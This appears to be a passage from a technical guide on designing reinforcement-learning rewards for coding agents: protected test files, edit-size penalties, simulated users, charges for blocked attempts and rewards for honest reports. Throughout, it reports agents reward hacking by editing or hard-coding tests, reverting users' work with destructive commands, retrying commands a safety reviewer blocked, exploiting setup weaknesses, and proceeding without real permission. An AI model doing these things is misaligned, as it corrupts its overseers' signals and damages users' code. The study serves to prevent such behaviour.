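These and other adjustments, including easier tasks, reduced reward hacking in two other settings. In a medical chat task where the model could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell to the level of models trained without the loophole. In a biography task that rewarded invented details, the improved judge stopped almost all hacking, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. None of the methods tested fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance.

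For protected files, the designer can avoid much of this trouble by basing the penalty on a file comparison and using the judge only for auditing. The judge then doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't directly push the agent to persuade it. If the audit finds a new way around the rules, the designer can often add a programmed check for it before the next training run.

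## Rewarding changes that stay within the task

An agent can leave every protected file alone and still change far more than it should. If asked to fix `page_count`, it might change one line so that the function rounds up correctly, then add 30 lines of input checks that nobody requested. The tests pass and the detector finds no violation, but the repository's owner has to review all 31 lines. A diff-scope term lowers the reward for such changes and for changes in places the task doesn't permit.

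### How much and where

Size and place need separate formulas. Suppose a rollout changes n lines, of which n_out are outside the places the task permits, and the designer allows b lines before charging for size:

size charge = max(0, n − b) / b

place charge = n_out

The designer multiplies each penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The permitted places are the files that the designer's lists allow the agent to change or create, subject to the exceptions on those lists. The following comparison shows three changes to the pagination repository under a 10-line limit.

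| Change | Lines changed | Size charge | Place charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the 3 to a 2 in `tests/test_pagination.py` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rounds up, adds the page count to `api/openapi.yaml`, regenerates `src/client.py` and adds a new test file | 54 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Rounds up and adds 30 lines of input checks to `src/pagination.py` | 31 | 2.1 | 0 |

The size limit allows the violation and rejects the long, legitimate fix. Even if the designer excludes the 38 of the fix's 54 lines that come from the generator, the remaining 16 exceed the limit. The penalty based on edit location catches the violation and allows the fix, but it misses the unnecessary checks because they are in a permitted file.

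Penalizing the share of changed lines outside the permitted places, n_out / n, avoids penalizing long tasks more heavily, but an agent can lower the share by adding harmless lines in permitted places. For example, adding nine lines of new tests to the test edit lowers its share from 100% to 10%. The added lines wouldn't lower a penalty based on the count, n_out.

### Measuring over-editing

Over-editing means fixing a bug correctly while changing more code than the fix requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured it on 400 short Python functions with known solutions and tests. They put one or two small errors into each solution, for instance by replacing `<` with `<=`, and kept the broken function if it then failed its tests. Because they inserted the errors themselves, they knew a minimal repair for each function. Half of these repairs change a single token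 (here, a word, number or symbol in the code).

Their measure uses edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another. They divide this by the length of the longer version, which gives a distance d between 0 and 1. If C is the broken code, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

e(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of zero means the model changed as much as the known repair did. In one task, a one-line fix passes all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including validation and data conversion that no test required. A model can repair most functions and still make unnecessary changes. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort repaired 82% of the functions with an average excess of 0.30, while Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning repaired 92% with an excess of 0.07.

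Over-editing can also change what a program does. Among 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, about 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects in ways the tests didn't catch.

To check the measure, three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without seeing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair also had the smaller excess distance 94.8% of the time. But in a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess distance, 17 of the 96 clear cases were valid alternative fixes. A training reward based on this measure would lower the scores of those fixes too.

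The easiest remedy is to ask models to keep as much of the original code as possible, which reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. A designer who penalizes large edits should put this instruction in the prompt anyway, to tell the agent what the reward depends on.

### Training for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues then trained models with a reward that combines the test result with the excess distance:

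r(M) = 0.1 − e(M) if the repair passes the tests

r(M) = −0.2 if it fails or isn't valid code

| Outcome | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, excess 0.05 | 0.1 − 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Passes, excess 0.30 | 0.1 − 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passes, excess 0.35 | 0.1 − 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Fails | fixed | −0.20 |

A working repair with an excess of 0.30 scores the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess scores worse. If these four outcomes form a group, the mean reward is −0.15. The researchers subtract this mean from each reward, which gives the four rollouts +0.20, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.05. The update therefore discourages the largest working repair twice as strongly as the failure.

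A reward that penalizes larger edits may be acceptable when every bug has a known one-line fix. In a repository, where a correct fix can be long, the same reward could teach an agent to fail rather than make a large repair. A designer can avoid this by capping the size penalty so that every passing rollout scores above every failing one.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 4,141 broken programs and tested it on familiar kinds of bug and on 20 kinds that weren't in training. They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods:

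- **Imitating known repairs:** the model learns to reproduce the minimal repairs.
- **Imitating its own small repairs:** the model writes eight repairs for each program and learns to reproduce the three smallest that pass.
- **Learning from pairs:** the model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.

| Training method | Success on familiar bug types | Success on unseen bug types | Excess on unseen bug types | Change on a general coding benchmark |
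|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Learning from pairs | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The low excess in the first row counts only the repairs that passed, and more than half failed on unseen bug types. Reinforcement learning produced much smaller repairs than the other two methods at nearly the same success rate, and it was the only method that didn't reduce general coding skill.

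In a repeat of the experiment with exactly one error per program, the untrained model had a success rate of 74.5% and an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 75.3% and cut the excess to 0.024, so the model made smaller repairs without becoming much better at fixing bugs. Training a small add-on to the network gave nearly the same results as training all its weights. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference and not a new coding skill.

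They also tested which parts of the reward mattered, again on unseen bug types:

| Reward | Success rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The added complexity score measures extra branches and nesting, and including it made the repairs larger. The good result for edit size alone depends on how the researchers built the tasks, since the correct solution is nearly always a tiny change. In most repositories, an agent rewarded only for small edits would do best by changing nothing.

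The trained models also made smaller repairs to real bugs. The researchers tested them on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, using only bugs confined to a single method. The 4B model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its success rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14B model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its success rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The training had used Python programs with artificial errors, so this is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one language or to those errors. But the excess is averaged over only the few bugs each model could fix, and none of those fixes spanned several files.

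### Charging for size only when the task is within reach

Penalizing large edits can hinder an agent that is still learning to solve a task. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore apply their penalty only to groups in which enough rollouts are already correct. When they rewarded only correctness while training a 7-billion-parameter model to repair Verilog, a hardware description language, its success rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%. But the share of attempts that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%, because the model had learned to rewrite programs until they worked.

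Their method, PRepair, gives an incorrect repair 0. A correct one earns 1 if the group's success rate is below a threshold α. Above the threshold, it earns

1 − β × sigmoid(z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the repair's size differs from the average correct repair in its group, and the sigmoid turns z into a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.05, every correct repair earns at least 0.95, so a large correct repair never scores below a failure. The reward doesn't need a reference repair, because the other rollouts show how much code a solution takes.

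| Training of the 7B model | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Keeping the penalty for edit size low mattered more than when it was applied. With the threshold at 0.8 and β at 0.05, 91.2% of the Python repairs were correct and 81.6% were both correct and small. With no threshold and the same β, the figures were 90.7% and 81.7%. With the threshold at 0.8 and β raised to 0.25, they were 88.8% and 77.9%. The threshold might matter more for a model that starts out weaker.

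The size penalty can have a large effect despite the small β if the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four small and four large repairs, all correct. The small and large repairs differ in reward by only about 0.02, but the small ones get an advantage of +1 and the large ones −1. If one of the large repairs fails instead, the small ones get +0.41, the remaining large ones +0.34, and the failure −2.64. The size penalty is therefore strongest in groups where every rollout succeeds.

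The penalty lets the agent learn from these groups of rollouts, which an ordinary reward would waste. But the same ±1 applies even if the larger repairs are only one useful line longer than the smaller ones. The designer can prevent this by treating repairs of nearly the same size as equal.

### Charging more for changes in the wrong place

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, use a reward that distinguishes places. Their model receives a file and a snippet of updated code and has to produce the complete new file, with everything outside the requested edit unchanged. A perfect result earns 1, and otherwise the reward is

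max(0, 1 − 0.25 × wrong lines inside the target area − 0.35 × changed lines outside it)

An edit that leaves out two required lines scores 0.5, and a complete edit that also alters two unrelated lines scores 0.3. These scores suit someone who would rather finish an edit by hand than search a long file for unexpected changes. Because the reward can't fall below 0, altering three lines outside the target area results in the same score as altering 300.

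The results don't show that the heavier penalty reduces side effects. Jiang and colleagues compared the model trained with the reward to one trained to imitate correct files. Side effects made up 36.2% of the first model's errors and 41.8% of the second's, but the researchers caution that a lower share doesn't prove there were fewer side effects. The first model got 93.8% of the 1,637 test cases right and the second 94.4%, so each made just under 40 side-effect errors.

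On 51 files too long for the usual test, the model trained with the reward was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the imitating model. Most of both models' errors were side effects. The study didn't train a model with equal penalties for both kinds of error, so it's unknown whether the difference between 0.25 and 0.35 helps.

### Scaling the charge to the developer's edit

A fixed limit is too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, use the size of the human edit to set the scale. They trained Olmo3 7B to edit functions from real Rust projects after another language model had rewritten them, because they had found that most models change more when they edit another model's code. They measure an edit by multiplying its changed characters plus one by its changed lines plus one. If D_m is this product for the model's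 edit and D_h for the developer's, the similarity reward is

R_sim = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m / D_h)

They multiply this by an execution reward, which gives 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. In the next table's example, the developer changed 40 characters on two lines.

| The model's output | Execution reward | Similarity reward | Total |
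|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit of the same size as the developer's | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Correct edit with twice the characters and twice the lines | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A correct edit scores below an unchanged function once D_m is more than about twice D_h. This holds only if the unchanged function still works with the rest of the project, which it often didn't. But when it does, multiplying the two rewards can give a model more for leaving the function unchanged than for attempting the edit, especially if the model is weak and usually gets requested edits wrong.

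The training reduced edit size by about half or more, which a prompt asking for minimal edits didn't do consistently. The share of edits that passed every test rose for code written by four of the five models, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% for Qwen's code. For code Olmo3 7B had written itself, the share fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. The trained model also kept its edits in scope. In one task that required a new case for another processor architecture, the untrained model invented a new data type with invalid syntax, while the trained model added only the case.

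However, the trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of its outputs. It was especially likely to skip small requested changes, such as using a new name after a rename elsewhere in the project. In one function, it kept the error type `LexError` when the task was to replace it with `Reject`, a simple substitution that the untrained model made correctly. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues call this under-editing and attribute it to the similarity reward.

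### Rewards for whole repositories

All the experiments so far cover a single function or file, but a penalty based on where an agent edits matters most when the agent can edit a whole repository. No published experiment appears to have tested a reward for keeping an agent's final changes within the files that the human fix changed.

**Similarity to the human patch** combines the size, location and wording of a change in one number. In *SWE-RL* (2025), the reward was the textual similarity between the model's patch and the human one, from 0 to 1. When only an exact match earned a reward, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a language model's judgment of whether two patches meant the same thing worked better than textual similarity. Textual similarity tended to be an unreliable reward below 0.5, probably because two correct patches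 can share very little text.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) **penalized patch size** when training the agent in *BoostAPR*. They scored each patch on whether it applied, how many tests it passed and how large it was, with a cap on the size penalty. They then trained a second model to predict these scores and used its predictions as a reward. The final agent solved 40.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 percentage points more than the starting model, but this result reflects the whole method, not the size penalty alone. The scoring model receives only the patch, without the issue, so it can't judge whether the task permits a change to a particular file.

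**Finding the right files** is easier to reward than editing only those files. *A^2Agent* (2026) trains an agent to name the files, classes and functions that need changing, but the agent doesn't edit them. *SWE-MILE* (2026) gives a coding agent a small reward when it first opens relevant files, whatever it changes later. *CASPER* (2026) compares the files in the agent's patch with those in the human patch, but uses the result to test agents rather than train them. It calculates recall, the share of the human patch's files that the agent also changed, so editing extra files doesn't lower the score.

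A training reward would also need precision, the share of the agent's changed files that appear in the human patch. Even then, the files in the human patch make a poor list of permitted files. The original fix for the pagination bug changed `src/pagination.py` and added a test to `tests/test_pagination.py`, a file that is now protected. Suppose one agent repairs the function and puts its new test in a new file, as `AGENTS.md` requires, while another repairs the function and deletes a test from the existing file.

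| Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function, adds `tests/test_last_page.py` | 50% | 50% |
| Repairs the function, deletes a test from `tests/test_pagination.py` | 100% | 100% |

A reward for agreement with the human patch would favor the violation, so the designer first has to remove protected files from the human list and exclude authorized changes, such as the new test, from the comparison. The first agent then scores 100% on both measures, while the second agent's precision falls to 50%.

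Until someone tests a reward like this, a reasonable starting point is a small, capped penalty for the size of the change, applied only to passing rollouts, and a separate penalty for lines changed in places the agent was told to leave alone. The cap ensures that a long passing fix still scores higher than a failure. A change to an unexpected file that no rule covers, such as a fix for the similar rounding error in `src/search.py`, can still add to the size penalty without triggering the penalty for off-limits lines.

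### How a diff-scope term misfires

**A reference patch can make equally good fixes score differently.** Suppose the human fix for the pagination function is the first of these three lines, and the designer uses the reward from Zhu and colleagues. The original line has four tokens.

| Correct fix | Tokens changed / longer version | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return -(-items // per_page)` | 4 / 8 = 0.50 | 0 | +0.10 |
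| `return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page` | 6 / 10 = 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| `return math.ceil(items / per_page)` | 6 / 9 = 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.07 |

The first and second fixes do the same thing, and many programmers would find the third the easiest to read, though it also needs an import. The differences are this large because the function has only one line, but the example shows that the agent can learn to match the size of one programmer's solution because doing so earns a higher reward. PRepair counts changed lines instead of comparing against a reference, so it would treat the first two fixes as equal, but it would still penalize the third more because the import adds a line. Allowing small differences without a penalty removes most of this bias.

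Under-editing is difficult to see in the reward because the designer wanted small patches. Suppose a fix adds an argument to a function that the program calls in twelve places, and the tests cover only ten of them. An agent that updates only those ten calls passes the tests with a smaller patch than one that updates all twelve, so a penalty on patch size gives it a higher reward even though it leaves two calls broken. The designer should track how often the agent returns the code unchanged or fails tests of requested behaviour, and include tasks whose tests cover every place that needs an update.

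Penalizing large edits can also discourage **necessary refactoring**. Some bugs have no good local fix because the faulty logic exists in several copies or the current structure can't support the requested behaviour. Zhu and colleagues exclude such tasks from their study. A limit scaled to the human patch allows for refactoring if the original programmer also refactored, and PRepair's comparison allows for it if every correct rollout needs it. Neither helps a rollout that refactors when the others find a quick workaround. If the issue asks for a refactoring, the designer should turn off the size penalty for that task.

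**Agents can also make a patch small without making it simple.** If the penalty is per line, an agent can reduce it by putting several statements on one line. Running a formatter before counting lines prevents this, as does counting tokens instead. Neither prevents hard-coding, because a hard-coded answer such as `if items == 41: return 3` is short. If the tests accept that answer, a size penalty strengthens the incentive to hard-code whenever the real fix is longer.

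### Economy of change and respect for a limit

A size penalty teaches an agent to make small changes, which can conflict with teaching it to leave protected files alone. The pagination group has three honest passes, three failures and two test edits. If the grader runs the edited tests without penalizing the edits, all five passing rollouts have an advantage of +0.77 before any size penalty. Each honest pass changes 12 lines, including a new test, and each test edit changes one. If the designer subtracts 0.01 per changed line from the reward for passing rollouts, the honest passes receive 0.88 and the test edits 0.99. Their advantages become +0.67 and +0.92, so the size penalty makes the test edits the most strongly reinforced behaviour.

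Restoring the tests at grading removes this problem, because the test edits then score 0. But an agent that repairs the function and also makes a needless one-line change to a protected file still loses only 0.01. Small edits to tests, version numbers and build settings can do a lot of damage, but a penalty based on edit size is close to zero for them.

A penalty based on where an edit is made comes closer to the aim, but only if it exceeds the reward a violation can bring. With AiXapply's penalty of 0.35 per line and a grader that runs the edited tests, changing the 3 to a 2 gets a reward of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, while an honest failure gets 0. On a task the agent can't solve, the penalty would have to exceed 1 to make the edit worse than failing. A per-line penalty also treats one changed line in a protected file as a third as bad as three, although one line may be enough to disable a test.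 Designers should therefore use the detector and a fixed penalty for protected files, and the diff-scope term for changes that are only unnecessary.

None of these experiments tested whether a preference for small changes reduces violations. Their models returned a patch, a single function or a single file, and the researchers didn't measure edits to protected files. The task in *AiXapply* comes closest, since every line outside the requested edit is off limits. But the model in that task receives the exact change to make and gains nothing by altering other lines, whereas an agent with a failing test can gain a great deal by changing the test.

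## Rewarding restraint and penalizing blocked attempts

A lock alone gives the agent no reason to stop trying to edit a protected file, and a penalty alone works only if the detector catches enough violations. Designers can also reward the agent for leaving other people's work alone, penalize attempts that a lock blocks, or reward the agent for reporting that it can't finish without a protected file.

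### A simulated user who edits the same files

Programmers often keep working in a repository while an agent works there. OpenAI noticed that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while they worked. An agent that finds unfamiliar changes in a file may run `git reset --hard`, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files, including the user's.

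OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same remedy. During reinforcement learning, a "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent received positive reinforcement if it didn't revert them. Neither card gives the size of this reward or explains how it combines with the task reward.

In the pagination repository, the simulated user could add a line to `src/pagination.py` that limits `per_page` to 100, just after the agent rewrites `page_count`. When the agent next reads the file, it can keep the new line and edit around it, or restore its own earlier version. The grader has the line the user added, so a file comparison is enough to check whether it is still there.

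This training needs writable files because the agent must keep editing the file that contains the user's changes. Even if a lock could protect only the user's line, every rollout would keep the line and earn the same bonus, so the bonus would cancel out of the advantages and would not affect training.

With the group-relative advantage, adding a bonus to every rollout that keeps the user's line has the same effect as subtracting the same amount from every rollout that reverts it. The two sets of rewards differ by a constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. A bonus can therefore be too small, just as a penalty can. Suppose three of eight rollouts fix the bug and keep the line, two fix the bug but revert the line, two fail and keep it, and one fails and reverts it. If a fix earns 1 and the bonus is 0.5, the mean is 0.94, so a fix that reverts the line still scores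 above average and training reinforces it. The bonus must exceed 0.6 for such a fix to score below average.

An agent that does nothing also keeps the user's line, so it would earn the bonus. The designer can withhold the bonus from failed rollouts, but in this example the bonus would then have to exceed 1, and groups in which every rollout fails would provide no training signal about the user's edits. The simulated user should also act at a point that every rollout reaches, such as the agent's first change to the file. If the user's edit comes after 20 minutes, agents that finish sooner miss the bonus, and training favours slow work.

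The main difficulty is designing the simulated user, whose edits have to conflict with the agent's work without making the task impossible or the tests wrong. The effort is worthwhile when protection depends on who wrote a line, because a list of protected paths can't distinguish lines by author.

### What the destructive-action scores measure

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destructive actions. It later added a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long rollout without undoing the user's. The scores for both tests come from the addendum and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better.

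| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated user. GPT-5.2-Codex was trained with a simulated user and scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it, but the addendum doesn't say whether earlier models had the same training. GPT-5.3-Codex scored another 0.12 higher, but for that model OpenAI also added prompting to Codex CLI so that it would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The gain could come from the training, the prompting or other differences between the models.

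GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions, but worse on both measures of the harder clean-up test. In the simulated-user training, the agent could earn the bonus by leaving the user's changes alone. A clean-up task requires it to delete some changes and keep others, so it has to know which ones it made. OpenAI has since trained agents on this task too, with simulated user work that they must protect. Later models score much higher, although GPT-5.5 still scores only 0.57 for preserving the user's work.

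For protected files, this suggests that a designer should include tasks where the agent must change one part of a file and leave another part alone. An agent trained only to avoid editing protected content may do badly when a task requires it to edit nearby lines.

Neither test measures whether an agent edits tests to make them pass. The newsletter post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by thezvi, quotes the developer Christopher Ehrlich, who used GPT-5.3-Codex to translate the game SimCity into another programming language. He complained that it would still "change tests to make them pass". This is one person's experience, and it is consistent with a score of 0.88, because an agent can preserve all of the user's recent edits and still weaken a test.

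thezvi also suggests special protection for the few commands that cause most of the damage, such as `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and `git push --force`, which can overwrite the shared history. The model would have to stop and consider whether the command was necessary. In a training environment, the tool could return a warning the first time and run the command only if the agent repeated it. As the post acknowledges, an agent can get the same result with other commands. A warning is therefore useful against carelessness but not against an agent that is determined to delete something.

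### Deducting for attempts that a lock stops

A lock with penalized attempts needs a much less accurate detector than leaving the file open and penalizing violations. Suppose the agent fixes the bug with probability q, whether or not it first tries to edit the test. The detector catches a fraction d of attempts and wrongly flags a fraction f of other rollouts, and the grader subtracts a charge c from each flagged rollout. On average, the two kinds of rollout earn

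with an attempt: q − d × c

without an attempt: q − f × c

Attempting an edit is therefore worse whenever d is greater than f. If the file were open and the grader ran the edited test, d would have to exceed f by more than 35 percentage points on a task with a 30% success rate, even with a detected violation scored at −1. The threshold is lower with a lock because an undetected attempt earns nothing extra.

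The charge also makes up for small gaps in the lock. If a fraction g of attempts gets through and makes the test pass, attempting still doesn't pay as long as

g × (1 − q) < (d − f) × c

With a charge of 0.25, a gap of 50 percentage points between d and f, and a 5% success rate, the lock can fail on up to about 13% of attempts before they become profitable. A designer shouldn't plan on a lock that fails this often, but a modest charge can remove the incentive to exploit one overlooked route.

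Penalizing blocked attempts takes little extra work if the designer has already built a lock. The log of attempts should come from the operating system or the editing tool, because a command can suppress its own error messages. An agent has less incentive to conceal a blocked attempt than a successful violation, because a concealed blocked attempt gets no more reward than no attempt at all.

No public experiment seems to have compared coding agents trained with and without a penalty for blocked attempts while keeping the same files locked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company penalized cheating and unauthorized actions while training the model, but doesn't give the size of the penalties or say whether they applied to blocked attempts.

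### Harmless probing

If every failed write is penalized as an attempt, the agent may learn to avoid useful actions such as formatting code and checking permissions. A formatter that runs on the whole repository will fail when it reaches a locked test. An agent may also run `touch tests/test_pagination.py`, which only updates the file's timestamp, to find out whether it can write to the file. Such a check is one way to discover a limit before breaking it.

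The designer should therefore look at what the agent was trying to do and what it did after the error. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it tests how models respond to Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. Each test begins just after Auto-review has blocked a command. The model may end the task or look for a safer alternative, but it fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the setup.

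GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts at maximum reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying. It exploited a weakness in only 0.3% of rollouts. A penalty that covered only successful or elaborate bypasses would have missed most of these failures.

For the pagination task, a reasonable set of charges would be:

| What the log shows | Charge |
|---|---|
| The agent lists permissions with `ls -l` or checks them with `test -w` | None |
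| The agent runs `touch` on the test once | None |
| A formatter reaches the locked test and fails | None |
| The agent tries to edit the test before it has seen the rule | None; the error states the rule |
| The agent tries to edit the test after it has seen the rule | 0.25 |
| The agent tries to delete the test, change its permissions or replace its folder after seeing the rule | 0.5 |

These amounts are a starting point. The grader should apply only the largest penalty, once per rollout, so that a confused agent doesn't lose 5 points for repeating a command 20 times. The penalty should also be small enough that an agent that reads the error and then fixes the bug keeps a positive advantage. In the earlier eight-rollout example, a deduction of more than two thirds was too large for this. Before training, the designer can replay honest rollouts and count how many the grader penalizes.

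### Rewarding an honest report

An agent that can't finish its task without changing a protected file needs an acceptable way to stop. Otherwise, it gets a reward of 0 for stopping honestly, the same as for working aimlessly until time runs out, and it might get more only by editing the file.

A designer can create such a task by putting a mistake in the visible test file. Suppose `test_full_pages` now asserts that 40 items at 20 per page need 3 pages. The agent still has to fix the issue so that a partly full last page appears, and its instructions are to make all visible tests pass without changing them. A correct function returns 2 for 40 items, so the agent can pass the faulty test only by editing it or adding a special case. The right response is to fix the rounding, leave the test failing and report the mistake. The grader checks the repair with its own correct tests.

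The solvable version is identical except that the test has the right number. The rewards could then be:

| What the agent does | Solvable version | Blocked version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task | 1 | Not possible |
| Stops and reports an obstacle | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stops or fails without a report | 0 | 0 |
| Edits a test or writes a special case | −1 | −1 |

In the blocked version, the agent earns 0.8 only if the rounding works and the report names the faulty test, both of which a program can check. The small deduction in the solvable version discourages the agent from blaming an obstacle whenever it fails.

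A fixed reward for every report would be simpler, but it would encourage agents to give up. If any report earned 0.5, an agent with a 30% chance of finishing a solvable task would earn more on average by reporting an obstacle immediately. To prevent this, the reward would have to be below the agent's success rate on the hardest solvable task, which may be close to zero.

With separate rewards for correct and false reports, the agent's choice depends on how likely it is that the task is blocked. Let p be that probability and q the chance that the agent finishes if the task is solvable. Reporting earns more on average than continuing when

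0.8 × p − 0.2 × (1 − p) > q × (1 − p)

The table gives the value of p above which reporting pays.

| Reward for a report | 60% chance of finishing | 30% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for any report | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 if correct, −0.2 if false | 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.2 if correct, −0.2 if false | 80% | 71% | 56% |

The middle row is a sensible compromise. An agent that is making good progress keeps working unless it has strong evidence of an obstacle, while a stuck agent needs less evidence to stop. With the values in the last row, even a stuck agent should keep trying until an obstacle is more likely than not.

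A high reward for honest reports also makes violations less attractive. Suppose a violation earns 1 if undetected and −1 if caught, on a task the agent can't solve. Without a reward for reporting, the detector has to catch at least half of violations to remove the incentive to violate. If an honest report earns 0.8, catching 10% is enough.

These thresholds describe average rewards, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation changes the balance between rewarding and penalizing reports. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight report an obstacle and the other six fail silently. Each report has an advantage of +1.73 if the task is blocked and −1.73 if it is solvable, even though the rewards are 0.8 and −0.2. If the agent can't tell blocked tasks from solvable ones, the number of each then matters more than the reward values in determining whether it learns to report. Omitting the division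 lets the reward values control this.

The share of blocked tasks should stay low. If 30% of tasks are blocked, an agent with a 5% chance of finishing a solvable task may benefit from reporting a block before it has examined anything, but it doesn't benefit if only 10% are blocked. Requiring the report to name the right file further reduces the benefit of guessing.

Blocked tasks take more work to build than the other options in this section because someone has to confirm that no permitted solution exists. If a bug is in vendored code, for example, an agent may be able to correct the result in a wrapper without touching the protected file. Penalizing that solution, or requiring the agent to report that it was blocked, would discourage good engineering. The effort is most worthwhile for agents that will work unattended in repositories with outdated tests, missing permissions or contradictory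 rules.

Developers can also create an obstacle by removing something the agent needs. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, the model gets a task that would normally require a search but has no search tool. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. The evaluation tests honesty and isn't a training method, but developers could build training tasks the same way, for instance by withholding a package that the fix requires.

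### Asking for permission

Sometimes asking for permission is more useful than a final report, because the repository's owner may be happy to authorize the edit. According to OpenAI, Codex users can similarly approve running a command with full access when the model can't run it inside the sandbox.

OpenAI has trained models to ask for confirmation when they operate a computer. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking, it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow its own rules for high-risk actions and any additional rules a developer writes in the prompt, so developers can change when the model asks without retraining it. GPT-5.4 scored 0.94 on the general confirmation test, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

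In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplace applications, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written confirmation policy reduced its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The tests involved email, purchases and similar work, so the numbers may not apply to code repositories.

A reward for asking can also produce an agent that asks too often. OpenAI tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation among the deceptive behaviours it measures in ChatGPT. A coding environment can discourage them by slightly reducing the reward when the agent asks something the prompt or `AGENTS.md` already answers. The agent doesn't always have to stop while it waits for a reply. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra in Codex can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but waits for input on consequential decisions.

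Developers can train this behaviour with protected files by simulating a user. If the user agrees to the edit, the edit becomes authorized and finishing the task earns a reward of 1. If the user refuses or doesn't answer, the agent should leave the file alone and report what remains undone.

Training should include tasks in which the agent asks for permission and gets no reply or only an automated one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and OpenAI published the results. The model often asked for permission to take certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), even in some cases where its reasoning showed it had recognized them as automated. A reward for asking should therefore depend on what the agent does before a real answer arrives.

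### Mixing the arrangements

One training environment can combine these methods, with the strictest protection for the files that decide the reward. The copies of the tests used for grading should be inaccessible to the agent in every task, though the visible copies can be writable in some tasks.

| Files or situation | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Grading tests and settings, in every task | Withheld or locked |
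| Visible tests, in some tasks | Locked, with a small charge for attempts |
| Visible tests, in other tasks | Writable, with a penalty for unauthorized edits |
| Generated files, dependency files and other repository conventions | Usually writable, with a penalty for violations |
| The same kinds of file, when the task permits the edit | Writable, with no penalty |
| Files that a simulated user also edits | Writable, with a reward for keeping the user's changes |
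| Tasks that require an unauthorized edit | Writable, with a reward for a correct report |

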